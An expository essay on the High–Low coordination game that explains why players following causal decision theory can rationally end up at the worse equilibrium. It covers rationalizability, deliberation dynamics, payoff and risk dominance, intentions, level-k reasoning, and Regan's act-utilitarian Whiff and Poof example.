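# Why playing Low can be individually rational and collectively wrong in shared-payoff games

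## The High–Low game and two standards of rational choice

The High–Low game is a coordination problem from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two players each pick High or Low at the same time, without communicating. If both pick High, each gets 10. If both pick Low, each gets 5. If the picks differ, both get nothing. The rules are common knowledge, meaning each player knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

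| | Player 2: High | Player 2: Low |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: High** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: Low** | 0, 0 | 5, 5 |

Gold and Colman (2018) report in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* that virtually everyone picks High in experiments. It is harder to explain why High is the rational choice. On the usual account, a person should do whatever serves her best given what she expects of the others, so a player who expects Low does best by playing Low. Two players with that expectation get 5 each, half of what they could have had, even though each predicted the other's choice correctly and chose the best reply to it.

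### Three equilibria

The lecture slides *Game Theory Intro* define a finite game as a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a utility function for each player. The utility function assigns a number to every profile, which is a list of one action for each player, such as (High, Low). In High–Low, both players have the same utility function U, with U(High, High) = 10, U(Low, Low) = 5, and U(High, Low) = U(Low, High) = 0. A game in which the players' payoffs are equal in every outcome is called a common-payoff game, or shared-payoff game.

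A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given the other players' actions. A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every player's action is a best response to the others. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a mechanical way to find equilibria, which is to underline each player's highest payoff against each action of the other and look for cells with both numbers underlined. The best response is High against High (10 rather than 0) and Low against Low (5 rather than 0), so (High, High) and (Low, Low) are both equilibria. The mismatched profiles are not, because both players get 0 and either could get more by switching.

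There is one more equilibrium, because players may also randomise. Suppose player 2 plays High with probability q. Then High is worth 10q to player 1, and Low is worth 5(1 − q). If one of these is larger, player 1 should simply play that action, so she is willing to randomise only where they are equal:

10q = 5(1 − q), which gives q = 1/3.

The same calculation applies to player 2, so if each independently plays High with probability 1/3 and Low with probability 2/3, neither can gain by changing strategy. They then both play High 1/9 of the time, both play Low 4/9 of the time, and choose different actions the remaining 4/9, so the game is worth 10/9 + 20/9 = 10/3 to each. This equilibrium is worse for both players than settling on Low, and it puts twice as much weight on the poorer action. In a mixed equilibrium, a player's probabilities don't affect her own payoff; they are whatever makes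 her partner indifferent, and High, which pays double, needs only half the probability to match Low's expected payoff. The equilibrium is also fragile, because if player 2 plays High even slightly more than a third of the time, player 1's best response is to play High every time.

Both playing High is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, meaning that it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. Both playing Low is a coordination failure because everyone would prefer another available equilibrium, yet no player can gain by changing her action alone. The definition of Nash equilibrium does not distinguish between these outcomes, since both satisfy it. An argument by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which Gold and Colman retell, shows that if a game has a uniquely rational profile, that profile must be an equilibrium. Otherwise, each player could work out what the other would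 do, and at least one would not be playing her best reply. This argument rules out profiles in which the players choose differently, but it leaves both playing High and both playing Low as candidates.

### "What should I do?" and "What should we do?"

The economist Sugden illustrates the difficulty with a football example in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*. A player with the ball must pass left or right before an opponent reaches him, and a team-mate must run left or right to meet the pass. If both go left, there is a 10 per cent chance of a goal; if both go right, the chance is 11 per cent; otherwise there is none. The day before the match, their coach tells them that they should both go right in this situation. When the passer asks why, the coach answers that it gives the team its best chance. The passer replies that right is a good choice for him only if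 his team-mate also goes right, and that the coach has given the team-mate no more reason to do so than he has given the passer.

According to Sugden, the passer and the coach are asking different questions. The coach is telling the two players what they should do together. The passer wants to know what he should do, given what he expects the other player to do, and the coach has no answer to that.

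Call the passer's test the individual standard: an action is rational if it is best for the player given her beliefs about the others. Call the coach's test the collective standard: an action is rational if it belongs to the profile that gives the group most among all the profiles it could produce. (Game theorists also use "individually rational" for a payoff at least as good as a player could guarantee herself, which is a separate idea.)

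If a player of High–Low is sure that her partner will play High, she should play High by both standards, because it gets her 10 rather than 0 and (High, High) is the best profile for the pair. If she is sure that her partner will play Low, she should play Low by the individual standard, because it gets her 5 rather than 0. By the collective standard she should still play High, because that standard does not depend on her beliefs and (High, High), worth 10 to each player, is still the best profile.

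Gold and Colman argue that it is circular to say a sensible player would never expect Low because her partner can read the payoff table as well as she can. She has reason to play High only if she has reason to expect High from her partner, who has reason to play High only if he has reason to expect it from her. Common knowledge of the payoffs and of each player's rationality does not break the circle. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* works through a version with two friends and two parties, where meeting at the better party is worth 3 to each, meeting at the worse one 2, and missing each other 0. You should go to the worse party if you are more than 60 per cent confident that your friend Bob will. Bob will go there if he is more than 60 per cent confident that you will, and the same pattern can continue through your beliefs about each other's beliefs without contradiction. It is unclear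 how anyone could reason her way into such beliefs and, according to the textbook, equally unclear what evidence would rule them out.

One attempt to break the circle assumes that a player has no idea what her partner will do and so gives each action a probability of one half. High then has an expected payoff of 5 and Low 2.5, so she plays High. Gold and Colman call the argument fallacious. If it were valid, her partner could reproduce it, foresee that she would play High, and play High for certain, which contradicts the fifty-fifty belief. The objection is sound, but it refutes the premise without undermining the conclusion, since a player who was certain that her partner would play High would have even more reason to play it herself. However, no other belief about what her partner will do follows from the remaining assumptions.

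### Nobody is tempted

High–Low is easily mistaken for a milder version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a much more famous game in which individual and joint success also diverge. Two suspects each choose whether to confess or stay silent, and each cares only about his own sentence. With the textbook's payoffs, each gets −1 if both stay silent and −5 if both confess. If only one confesses, he gets 0 and his silent partner gets −8.

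| | High–Low | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Best profile for the pair | Both High: 10 each | Both silent: −1 each |
| Payoff to a player who leaves that profile alone | 0, a loss of 10 | 0, a gain of 1 |
| Best response if the other player does her part | High | Confess |
| Best response if she does not | Low | Confess |
| Nash equilibria | Both High; both Low; High with probability 1/3 each | Both confess: −5 each |

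A suspect in the Prisoner's Dilemma does better by confessing whatever his partner does, so he has a motive to abandon the joint optimum even when he is certain that his partner will stick to it. In High–Low, a player who is certain that the other will play High does best to play High too. Nobody can gain by leaving (High, High), and no outcome in the table lets one player gain at the other's expense. The problem in High–Low is therefore to find a reason for each player to expect High from the other.

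Making the players less selfish can change the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it leaves High–Low unchanged. Gold and Colman let each player count her own payoff with weight λ and the other's with weight 1 − λ, so that λ = 1 is pure egoism and λ = 0 pure altruism. In High–Low the two payoffs are equal in every cell, and λx + (1 − λ)x is just x, so the table keeps the same payoffs and all three equilibria. Equal weights do change the textbook's Dilemma. If the partner stays silent, silence is then worth −1 and confessing −4; if the partner confesses, silence is worth −4 and confessing −5. The suspects now stay silent whatever they expect. Sugden makes the point about High–Low with his footballers, whose payoffs are the same whether they want the goal for the win bonus or for the love of the team. Selfishness therefore cannot be what keeps players at Low, because they already want the same thing.

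### Where the game comes from

In an appendix to *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980; first published 1960) calls the High–Low game the "pure common-interest game" and gives it payoffs of 3, 1 and 0. He says the 3 is the solution only partly because it is the larger number. If the payoffs were 10 and 9, the players would hardly care which of the two they got, but they would care a great deal about avoiding zero. The extra unit would be valuable mainly as a signal, because without it the two options would look alike and, with no other clue, the players would match only half the time.

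Schelling then extends this to a case where the option that stands out does not have the highest payoff. There are four ways to match, three worth 10 and one worth 9, and the labels are scrambled so that nobody can tell the tens apart. Players who aim for a ten will probably fail to match. Only the 9 stands out, and Schelling thinks it has about as good a claim to be the solution as a lone 10 would have among nines. On his view, then, High attracts players largely because it is conspicuous. Gold and Colman accept that this may explain how people coordinate, but deny that it justifies their choices, because the conspicuousness of a combination of actions does not by itself give either player a reason to do her part in it.

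Sugden credits David Hodgson with first noticing the paradox, in a 1967 discussion of the game as a problem in ethics. Hodgson's players are perfect utilitarians, and the payoffs measure the overall good. If each player chooses the act that will do the most good given what the others do, nothing guides them to the better equilibrium, even when they all know that they share this aim. They reach it immediately by each following the rule that would do the most good if everyone followed it. Hodgson concluded that rule utilitarianism is not a special case of act utilitarianism, contrary to what many philosophers of the time supposed.

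The name "Hi-Lo" came later, and Gold and Colman trace it to unpublished manuscripts and talks by the economist Michael Bacharach in the mid-1990s. In *The Hi-Lo Paradox*, Bacharach (2006) treats the game as part of a wider embarrassment for game theory, which is central to the modern understanding of coordination but cannot straightforwardly explain some of its simplest forms. His remedy was team reasoning, in which each player works out what is best for the group and then does her part.

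*Reducing collective rationality to individual optimization in common-payoff games using MCMC* is the source of the version with payoffs of 10, 5 and 0. GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading the forum LessWrong, lists the post under 20 August 2018 and the user name jessicata. (MCMC stands for Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that search by random steps.) The post addresses whether one can set conditions of rationality for each player separately so that, if every player meets them, the group ends up at or near its best outcome. Its answer is a qualified yes, for players who get many practice rounds.

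### Rules for individuals

Decision theories are the natural candidates for such conditions. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected effects, treating whatever the act does not cause as fixed. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she chooses the act with the best expected outcome given that she performs it. Under functional decision theory (FDT), she chooses the output of her decision procedure that is best given that everything running the same procedure gives the same output. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), she picks the policy that she judges best before any observation, and then sticks to it. A policy is a rule that fixes what she does, possibly with probabilities, in each situation she may face. Neither player of High–Low can causally affect the other's pick, so CDT is equivalent here to the individual standard. The other theories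 allow a player to treat her partner's choice as linked to her own.

A theory could also simply tell everybody to play High. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten did something close to this when they added an axiom to their theory of games that rational players choose a payoff-dominant equilibrium whenever there is one. According to Gold and Colman, they regarded the axiom as a stopgap, and Harsanyi dropped it after reading an argument by Robert Aumann. That argument concerned a different game, the Stag Hunt, where each player wants her partner to cooperate whatever she herself intends to do, so her promise to cooperate gives the partner no information about what she will do. The argument doesn't apply to High–Low, where a player who meant to play Low would want her partner to play Low too and would have no motive to promise High. But a player who expects her partner to play Low gives up a payoff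 of 5 and gains nothing by following the axiom, and the axiom gives her no reason to do so.

Some philosophers think that individual rationality can supply a reason to play High. Sugden reads David Gauthier's "Coordination" (1975) as a defence of that view. In *Initiating Coordination*, Weirich (2007) argues for it in the case of ideal agents, who can maximise utility in forming their intentions as well as in acting on them. Such an agent forms the intention to play High because her partner, knowing what she is like, will foresee it and respond with High, which makes carrying out the intention her best act too. Weirich acknowledges that he assumes some of what the players know about each other without explaining how they came to know it. A sceptic will challenge that assumption, because players of High–Low don't know what their partners will do. This leaves open whether there is a rule that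 a player could have reason to follow on her own account and that guarantees High whenever everyone follows it.

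## When causal decision theory recommends Low

To apply CDT to High–Low, a player needs one number: her credence, or degree of belief, that her partner will play High. Call it p. Nothing she does affects his choice, so she uses the same p to evaluate both of her options:

expected payoff of High = 10p

expected payoff of Low = 5(1 − p)

CDT recommends Low when 5(1 − p) is greater than 10p, that is, when p is below 1/3. At p = 0.2, High has an expected payoff of 2 and Low has 4. At exactly 1/3 CDT is indifferent, which is why the same fraction appeared in the mixed equilibrium. For general payoffs H and L, the threshold is L/(H + L). It is below one half whenever H is larger than L, but varies widely, from about 47 per cent with payoffs of 10 and 9 to about 9 per cent with 10 and 1.

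In the 10-and-5 game, CDT recommends Low only to a player who is more than two-thirds confident that her partner will play Low. The theory doesn't determine how confident she should be. It takes p, her probability that her partner will play High, as an input, and recommends Low if p = 0.2 and High if p = 0.5. Because the recommendation always depends on p, the bad outcome supports only a narrow complaint against CDT, which is that it allows both players to have a p below 1/3. How much that complaint matters depends on whether rational players could have such beliefs.

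### What common knowledge of rationality rules out

Common knowledge that the two players, Ann and Bob, are rational sets up the same regress as in the choice between two parties. Each plays Low only if at least two-thirds confident that the other will. Each knows this about the other, so Ann must also consider how confident Bob is that she will play Low, and so on without end. She can meet every condition at once by being certain that Bob will play Low, certain that he is certain she will, and so on at every level. Certainty of High at every level is just as consistent.

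In other games, a chain like this does rule out an option. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a game in which one player's second option pays him more than his first whatever the other player does. She knows he will take the second option whatever he believes, so she can choose her best reply and the regress stops. In High–Low, the better action depends on what the partner does, so neither can be eliminated to start the reasoning.

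Pearce (1984) and Bernheim (1984) turned this kind of reasoning into a general theory. In *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, Pearce asked what the players' rationality and information imply about the outcome of a game. In *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, Bernheim assumed that each player treats the others' choices as uncertain events and maximises expected utility given some probabilities for them, and that it is common knowledge that everyone does this. An action is rationalizable if a player can justify it by an endless chain of conjectures like Ann's, in which every action that anyone expects is a best response to some belief that the next level of the chain supports.

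Bernheim also gives a mechanical way to find the rationalizable actions, which is to delete every action that is not a best response to any belief about the other players, then repeat with the remaining actions until no more can be deleted. In High–Low the first round deletes nothing, because High is a best response whenever p is at least 1/3 and Low is whenever p is at most 1/3. Both actions are therefore rationalizable, and so is every combination of them. Ann may play High because she expects Bob to play High, while Bob plays Low because he expects Ann to play Low. They both get 0, although neither has reasoned incorrectly. High–Low is thus a small example of Pearce's general point that rationalizable profiles need not be Nash equilibria.

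*Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) shows that in a two-player game, the players' expectations form an equilibrium if each knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational, and knows what the other expects. This knowledge would prevent the mismatch. If Ann knew that Bob expected Low from her, she would expect Low from him and would not play High. But the knowledge only makes the players' expectations consistent with each other, and two players who both expect Low, and know this about each other, also meet the conditions.

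Allowing for slips does not rule out Low either. Some game theorists discard equilibria that depend on complete certainty about the other player. In Bernheim's version of this test, each player must give every action at least a small probability ε. If Bob plays Low except for slips, Low is worth 5(1 − ε) to Ann and High is worth 10ε. Low is better for her as long as he slips less than a third of the time, so it passes a test in which the probability of a slip shrinks towards zero.

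Ann might instead reflect on what her own choice would reveal. The philosopher Harper (1993), in *Dynamic Deliberation*, calls an act ratifiable if, assuming she will do it, no other act looks better to her. He combines this with von Neumann and Morgenstern's assumption that the other player will work out her choice and make his best reply. Both High and Low are then ratifiable for Ann. If she assumes that she will play High, she expects High from Bob, and switching to Low would lower her payoff by 10. If she assumes that she will play Low, she expects Low from Bob, and switching to High would lower her payoff by 5.

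Under CDT, Ann cannot choose High on the grounds that the first assumption leads to 10 and the second to 5. That comparison lets Bob's action change along with hers, but her choice has no effect on his. The ratifiability test therefore holds Bob's action fixed while it compares her options. Gold and Colman discuss a theory of players who do compare the 10 with the 5, called strong Stackelberg reasoning, in which each player chooses as though her partner could anticipate her. Players who reason this way choose High.

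### Even odds

Common knowledge does not determine p, so any rational value for p must come from somewhere else. The principle of indifference sets p at one half because Ann has no evidence either way. Gold and Colman argue that this belief undermines itself, because if Bob could reproduce the argument, he would play High for certain.

The trouble begins even earlier, because the principle can give Ann two different probabilities for the same event from the same lack of evidence. Suppose she applies it to what Bob believes instead of what he will do. She has no idea how confident he is that she will play High, so she treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Bob plays High whenever his confidence is above 1/3, which covers two-thirds of the range, so her credence that he plays High should be 2/3. This differs from the probability she gets by applying the principle directly to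 his actions.

A defender of the argument can reply that both numbers are above 1/3, and that correcting the one half by thinking about Bob's reply only gives Ann more reason to play High. But this correction moves Ann further from 1/3 in whichever direction she already leaned, so the defence works only if she starts above 1/3. If she starts with p = 0.2, she is inclined to play Low, and a Bob who reproduced her reasoning would play Low for certain, so the same correction takes her from 0.2 to 0.

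### Deliberation that starts from even odds

The philosopher Brian Skyrms (1990) made this process of correction precise. In his model, a player who has not yet decided is in a "state of indecision", a set of probabilities for her own actions. She calculates what each action is worth, shifts some probability towards the better ones, and calculates again. Pacuit explains in *Dynamic Models of Rational Deliberation in Games* that the model assumes each player's starting state and adjustment rule are common knowledge. Ann can therefore work through Bob's calculations as well as her own, and at every stage she uses his current state as her estimate of what he will do.

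Skyrms does not insist on one rule of adjustment. He asks that it "seek the good". It may raise the probability of an action only if that action is worth more than the status quo, meaning the average value of the player's current mixture, and it must raise the total probability of the actions that are. One such rule, which Harper calls the Darwin dynamic because it comes from evolutionary game theory, multiplies the probability of each action by its value and divides by the value of the status quo:

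new P(High) = old P(High) × value of High ÷ value of status quo

Let both players start with the same probability x of playing High. High is then worth 10x to each and Low 5(1 − x). Dividing the update for High by the update for Low makes the status quo cancel, which leaves a simple rule for the odds of High against Low:

new odds = old odds × 10x ÷ 5(1 − x) = 2 × (old odds)²

The players' odds rise from 1 (even odds) to 2, then 8, then 128. The odds stay the same only if they start at 1/2, a probability of 1/3. If they start below that, they shrink at every stage.

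| Starting probability of High | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

The dividing line does not depend on the Darwin rule. With only two actions, the better one is always worth more than the average of the two, so any rule that seeks the good raises the probability of High when x is above 1/3 and lowers it when x is below. Skyrms also studied players who treat each stage of thought as if it were an observation. They start with the options equally likely and tally which action comes out best at each stage. From even odds in High–Low, their probability of High rises to 2/3, then 3/4, then 4/5, approaching 1 more slowly than under the Darwin rule.

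Deliberation can also repair a mismatch. Suppose Ann starts with a probability of 0.2 of playing High and Bob with 0.6. If each simply replied to the other's starting state, Ann would play High and Bob Low, and they would get nothing. Under the Darwin rule, each player's new odds are twice the product of the two players' old odds, so after one stage both have a probability of about 0.43 of playing High, and from there both move to High. This illustrates Skyrms's proof that, under his assumptions, the players come to rest only at a Nash equilibrium. But Low is also an equilibrium, and players who both start at 0.3 reach it without making any error in their deliberation.

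One half is easier to defend as a starting point than as a final belief, because a starting point is provisional and it is no objection that further thought would change it. In this respect Skyrms's model avoids Gold and Colman's charge. But the model takes the starting point as given, and Harper argues that it needs justifying. In his example, a player can take a sure 0.6 or make one of two risky moves. If both players start from even odds, she drifts towards the sure 0.6, even though, Harper argues, a partner who thought about why she might pass it up would know which risky move she had made and reply in a way that got her 1. Defending the model would require explaining why rational players would not start from even odds, and Harper points out that such an explanation would derive the probabilities from reasoning about the game, as classical game theory tried to do. In High–Low, that reasoning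 leads back to the circle. Even odds happen to be a good starting point there, but Skyrms's theory also allows a player to start at 0.3.

### Payoff dominance, risk dominance and promises

Under Harsanyi and Selten's payoff-dominance axiom, rational players always choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium, so if Ann knows that Bob is rational, her p is 1 and CDT itself recommends High. Ann can therefore follow the axiom without acting against her beliefs, as long as it is common knowledge that both players follow it. But the axiom doesn't help a player who does not already expect High. Bernheim makes a general version of this complaint about methods for picking out a single equilibrium. In his view, even a method that always picked one out would be a psychological hypothesis about what people expect, and it would hold only where everyone already recognised the chosen equilibrium as the obvious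 one.

Harsanyi and Selten had a second criterion that can point the other way. An equilibrium is risk-dominant, roughly, if it is the safer one when a player is unsure what the other will do. For a symmetric game with two actions, this comes to asking which action does better against a partner who is equally likely to choose either. The usual illustration is Aumann's version of the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters can cooperate to catch a stag or defect and go after hares:

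| | Player 2: Cooperate | Player 2: Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Cooperate** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Player 1: Defect** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and mutual cooperation is payoff-dominant. But if a hunter's partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect, her expected payoff is 4.5 from cooperating and 7.5 from defecting, so mutual defection is risk-dominant. She should cooperate only if she is at least seven-eighths confident that her partner will. In High–Low, both playing High is payoff-dominant and also risk-dominant, because High has the higher expected payoff against a partner who is equally likely to play High or Low.

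The arguments from even odds would lead to defection in the Stag Hunt, both for players who give each action a probability of one half and for deliberators who start at one half. Such players reach High in High–Low because High happens to be the safer action as well as the better one for the pair. They are not aiming at the best joint outcome, and they miss it in games where the safer action is not the better one for the pair.

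According to Gold and Colman, Harsanyi and Selten nevertheless put payoff dominance first because they thought that risk matters only when players are unsure about each other, and that a single payoff-dominant equilibrium removes the doubt. One might add that players who could talk would agree on that equilibrium, and that neither would then have a reason to break the agreement. Aumann attacked this last step in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), and his argument led Harsanyi to drop the axiom. In the table, a hunter who promises to cooperate gains if her partner believes her, whether she means it (9 rather than 0) or not (8 rather than 7), so he learns nothing from the promise that he could not already see from the payoffs.

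*Pre-Play Communications and Credibility* notes that Farrell and Rabin (1996) accepted Aumann's logic but suspected that talk would help people reach the efficient outcome anyway. The experiments in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* give some support to both views. In simple two-player coordination games, players converged on the worse equilibrium without communication, and communication moved them towards the better one. But its effect depended on the payoffs, and agreements were fragile in games like the Stag Hunt, where a player strictly prefers that her partner make one particular choice, whatever she does herself.

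High–Low lacks that feature, so Aumann's objection does not apply. A player who announced High and then played Low would get nothing if her partner believed her. Bob can therefore take Ann's announcement as evidence of what she will do, and once he believes it, she does best to keep her word.

This gives the axiom only limited support, for two reasons. First, High–Low is defined as a game without communication, and Bob cannot infer what Ann will do from the believability of a promise she never made. Second, even a real promise does not logically require p to equal 1. Bernheim observes that a player who has agreed on an equilibrium beforehand could still depart from it because he expects the other player to depart, because he thinks she expects him to, and so on. He calls this possible but improbable. Only a very strange pair would end up at Low after a single announcement before the game,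 though a pair that treated all talk as meaningless could do so without contradicting themselves.

### Intending to play High

Weirich tries to get the benefit of a promise without one, by letting Bob foresee what Ann intends. He begins with agents who cannot use their intentions this way. Following the philosopher Howard Sobel, he calls agents hyperrational if only an act's utility can move them to do it. A hyperrational Ann has what Weirich calls a "chicken-and-egg problem". She will form the intention to play High only if High is already her best act, but it is her best act only if Bob will play High, and he would do so only because he foresaw her intention.

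A fully rational agent, in Weirich's sense, may also evaluate the intention itself. If Bob foresees Ann's intention and replies to it, intending High leads to a payoff of 10 and intending Low leads to 5, so she should intend High. This improves on the ratifiability test, which both High and Low passed and which could not rank them.

However, Weirich requires that an intention be rational to form, to keep and to carry out, so good consequences alone are not enough. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle shows why. Someone will pay you a large sum if tonight you intend to drink an unpleasant but harmless toxin tomorrow. You get the money for the intention alone, so tomorrow you will have no reason to drink, and since you can foresee this, it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to. Ann's intention to play High meets Weirich's requirements if Bob foresees it, because his reply makes High her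 best act. Weirich compares her to a contestant whose belief that she will win makes her perform well enough to win. The contestant adopts the belief because it is useful, but once she has it, it is also well supported.

Weirich writes that the intention makes High more probable, and that any increase is enough to start the players moving towards coordination. But the 1/3 threshold shows that some increases are too small. If Bob gives High a probability of 0.05 and glimpsing Ann's intention raises it to 0.25, his best act is still Low, and under Skyrms's dynamics two players at 0.25 move back towards 0. The intention has to be visible and firm enough to raise Bob's probability above 1/3, which is a modest requirement for an intention he actually foresees.

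A harder question is how Bob knows Ann's intention. Weirich says that it does not causally influence him during the game. He foresees it, either because Ann announced it beforehand or because he knows her character. An announcement would work, for the reasons that defeat Aumann's objection here, but then the players have communicated and are playing a different game. If Bob relies on his knowledge of her character, he made his forecast before she formed the intention, so CDT treats the forecast as fixed, just as it treats his action as fixed. If he has predicted Low, her intention to play High won't change his prediction, and acting on it will lower her payoff by 5. Her intention may be good evidence that he has predicted High, but it doesn't cause him to predict it, so a strict causal theorist gives that evidence no weight in deciding what to intend.

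Weirich would answer that the players can know more about each other than the bare statement of High–Low includes. He suggests it may be common knowledge that at least one of them is an "instigator of coordination", the sort of person who forms such intentions. With that knowledge, p is high and CDT recommends High to both players. This gives ideal individuals a coherent way to reach the best outcome without giving up individual rationality, which is useful because some writers on the game deny that one exists. But p is high because the players know each other's character, and two equally rational players without that knowledge would still face the original problem.

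### Assuming that the other player thinks one step less

The remaining source of beliefs is a model of how people actually reason. In level-k theory, players differ in how many steps of strategic thought they take. Level-0 players do not think about their partners, and pick at random or follow some simple cue. A level-1 player assumes that her partner is at level 0 and chooses the best response, a level-2 player assumes that hers is at level 1, and so on. Cognitive hierarchy theory is similar, but its players expect a mixture of the levels below their own. Gold and Colman report experiments in which level 1 was the most common, followed by level 2.

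If level-0 players choose at random, a level-1 player of High–Low has p = 1/2, so she plays High. A level-2 player is therefore certain that her partner will play High and plays it too, as do players at every higher level. This fits experiments, in which nearly everyone picks High. It also makes the principle of indifference easier to defend, because the probability of one half is now a guess about people who might really choose at random, rather than about a partner who could reproduce the argument.

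On this account, the players no longer have common knowledge of rationality. A level-1 player believes that her partner is not reasoning at all. A level-2 player believes that her partner is rational but that he believes she is not. At every level, the chain of beliefs ends after finitely many steps with a player who doesn't try to respond to anyone. Gold and Colman point out that these beliefs are also often false. When two level-1 players meet, each expects the other to choose at random, when both are reasoning in the same way. They still coordinate on High, but each is wrong about why the other chose it.

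The players here do not choose High because they stop reasoning early, since cutting the chain short favours neither action. Bernheim considers players who make sure that their conjectures are consistent for the first k levels and do not look beyond. In High–Low, Low passes that test for every k, just as it passes the unlimited one, since a player can expect Low at each level she examines. The prediction depends entirely on how level-0 players behave, and Gold and Colman mention a worry that this may differ from one game to the next. If some cue, such as a sign pointing to Low or a habit carried over from another game, led level-0 players to choose High less than a third of the time, level-1 players would play Low, and so would every level above them.

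## Why each player can choose correctly while the group does badly

Even if Ann and Bob each knew for certain that the other was playing Low, Low would still be the correct choice for both under CDT, so better information would not stop them from playing it.

In the payoff table, Ann's choice fixes the row, so Bob compares only the two cells in that row. If she plays Low, he gets 0 from High and 5 from Low, so he plays Low too. Ann likewise compares only the two cells in Bob's column, and if he plays Low, so does she. Anyone applying the collective standard compares all four cells and finds the 10 at (High, High), which is outside both Ann's Low row and Bob's Low column.

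Both players have to switch to get from (Low, Low) to (High, High). Switching together raises the common payoff from 5 to 10, but each player controls only her own choice, and if she switches alone, the payoff falls to 0. If Bob could see Ann switch before he chose, he would switch too, raising the payoff from 0 to 10, but in High–Low they choose at the same time.

### Joint optima and equilibria

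In a common-payoff game, any profile with the highest possible payoff is a Nash equilibrium. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) credits this result to the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner (1972) and calls it obvious. To prove it, let U be the payoff that all players share, and let s* be a profile at which U is highest. If a player could gain by changing her action while the others kept theirs, the new profile would have a higher U than s*, which is impossible. Randomising cannot help her either, because her expected payoff would be an average of payoffs no higher than the one at s*.

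The proof works only if the players have equal payoffs, because otherwise a gain for one player may not be a gain for all. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a suspect who abandons mutual silence gains 1 while his partner loses 7, so mutual silence, the best profile for the pair, is not an equilibrium.

The converse of the theorem is false, and (Low, Low) is the counterexample. An equilibrium check compares (Low, Low) only with the two profiles that differ from it in one player's action, so it leaves out the comparison with (High, High). With ten players and two actions each, there are 1,024 profiles, and the check compares any one of them with only ten others. Comparing all the profiles soon becomes impractical because, as Emmons and colleagues point out, the table grows exponentially with the number of players.

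Collective rationality is therefore compatible with CDT. If each player expects the others to do their parts in the best profile, CDT recommends that she do hers, so nobody has to sacrifice anything or act against her beliefs. But CDT does not imply collective rationality, because players can all follow it and have true beliefs about each other at any equilibrium, including a poor one.

### Caring more about the other player

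Caring more about Bob would not change Ann's problem. If she averaged his payoff with hers, the table would stay the same, as it did for the altruistic players that Gold and Colman imagined. If she added his payoff to hers, High would be worth 20 and Low 10, but she would still need to be at least one-third confident that Bob would play High before playing it herself.

Concern for the other player helps more in the Stag Hunt, but it does not guarantee cooperation. If each hunter gives equal weight to both payoffs, mutual cooperation is still worth 9 and mutual defection 7, but a mismatch, which paid the cooperator 0 and the defector 8, is now worth 4 to each. A hunter should then cooperate if she is at least three-eighths confident that her partner will, rather than seven-eighths as before. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both still equilibria, and the hunters now have a common-payoff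 game of the High–Low type. Gold and Colman think such a change of payoffs can achieve no more than this in the Stag Hunt.

### Whiff and Poof

Act utilitarians hold that an act is right if and only if its consequences for everyone are at least as good as those of any other act open to the agent in the circumstances. *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (Regan 1980) tests this theory on two agents, Whiff and Poof, who can each push a button or leave it alone. The outcome has a value of 10 if both push, 6 if neither does, and 0 if only one does. Neither can influence what the other does.

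Both players act rightly if both push, but they also act rightly if neither does, because either one pushing alone would have turned the 6 into a 0. Regan calls act utilitarianism "indeterminate" because everyone can satisfy it in several ways, some with better results than others. The argument doesn't depend on what the agents believe. Regan judges Whiff's act by what Poof actually does, so a badly chosen probability can't explain the 6.

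*What We Together Ought to Do* (Dietz 2016) traces this structure to a 1965 article by Allan Gibbard, published two years before Hodgson's discussion, which Sugden took to be the first.

Regan answers several attempts to show that act utilitarianism requires both players to push. J. L. Mackie thought that rational people of goodwill who knew they were on the same side would choose the best combination as if they had arranged it. Regan agrees that they obviously should, but points out that Mackie never derives this from the act-utilitarian principle. The problem is that the players also satisfy the principle if neither pushes, even though both obviously should.

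Another attempt relies on symmetry. Whiff and Poof are in identical positions, so whatever is right for one must be right for the other, and both pushing is better than neither pushing. Regan replies with a game worth 3 if both push, 4 if exactly one does, and 0 if neither does. Acting alike gets them 3 at most, and they satisfy act utilitarianism only when one pushes and the other doesn't. So act utilitarianism itself doesn't require people in the same position to act alike.

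He also has a new objection to reasoning from even odds. The payoff is still 10 if both push and 6 if neither does, but it is now 5 if only Whiff pushes and 0 if only Poof does. If each assumes the other is equally likely to push or not, Whiff expects 7.5 from pushing and 3 from not pushing, so he pushes. Poof expects 5 from pushing and 5.5 from not pushing, so he doesn't push. They end up with 5, which is worse than either equilibrium. So assuming even odds can fail in a common-payoff game as well as in the Stag Hunt.

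A subtler argument for pushing fails, according to Regan, because it confuses two claims about Poof. The argument is that Poof is an act utilitarian, so he will push if Whiff pushes and won't if Whiff doesn't. Since 10 is more than 6, Whiff should push. But if Poof satisfies act utilitarianism, it follows only that his act is right given what Whiff actually does. The argument depends on the much stronger claim that Poof would have acted rightly whatever Whiff had done. If that were true of both agents, each one's act would have to determine the other's, with no communication between them.

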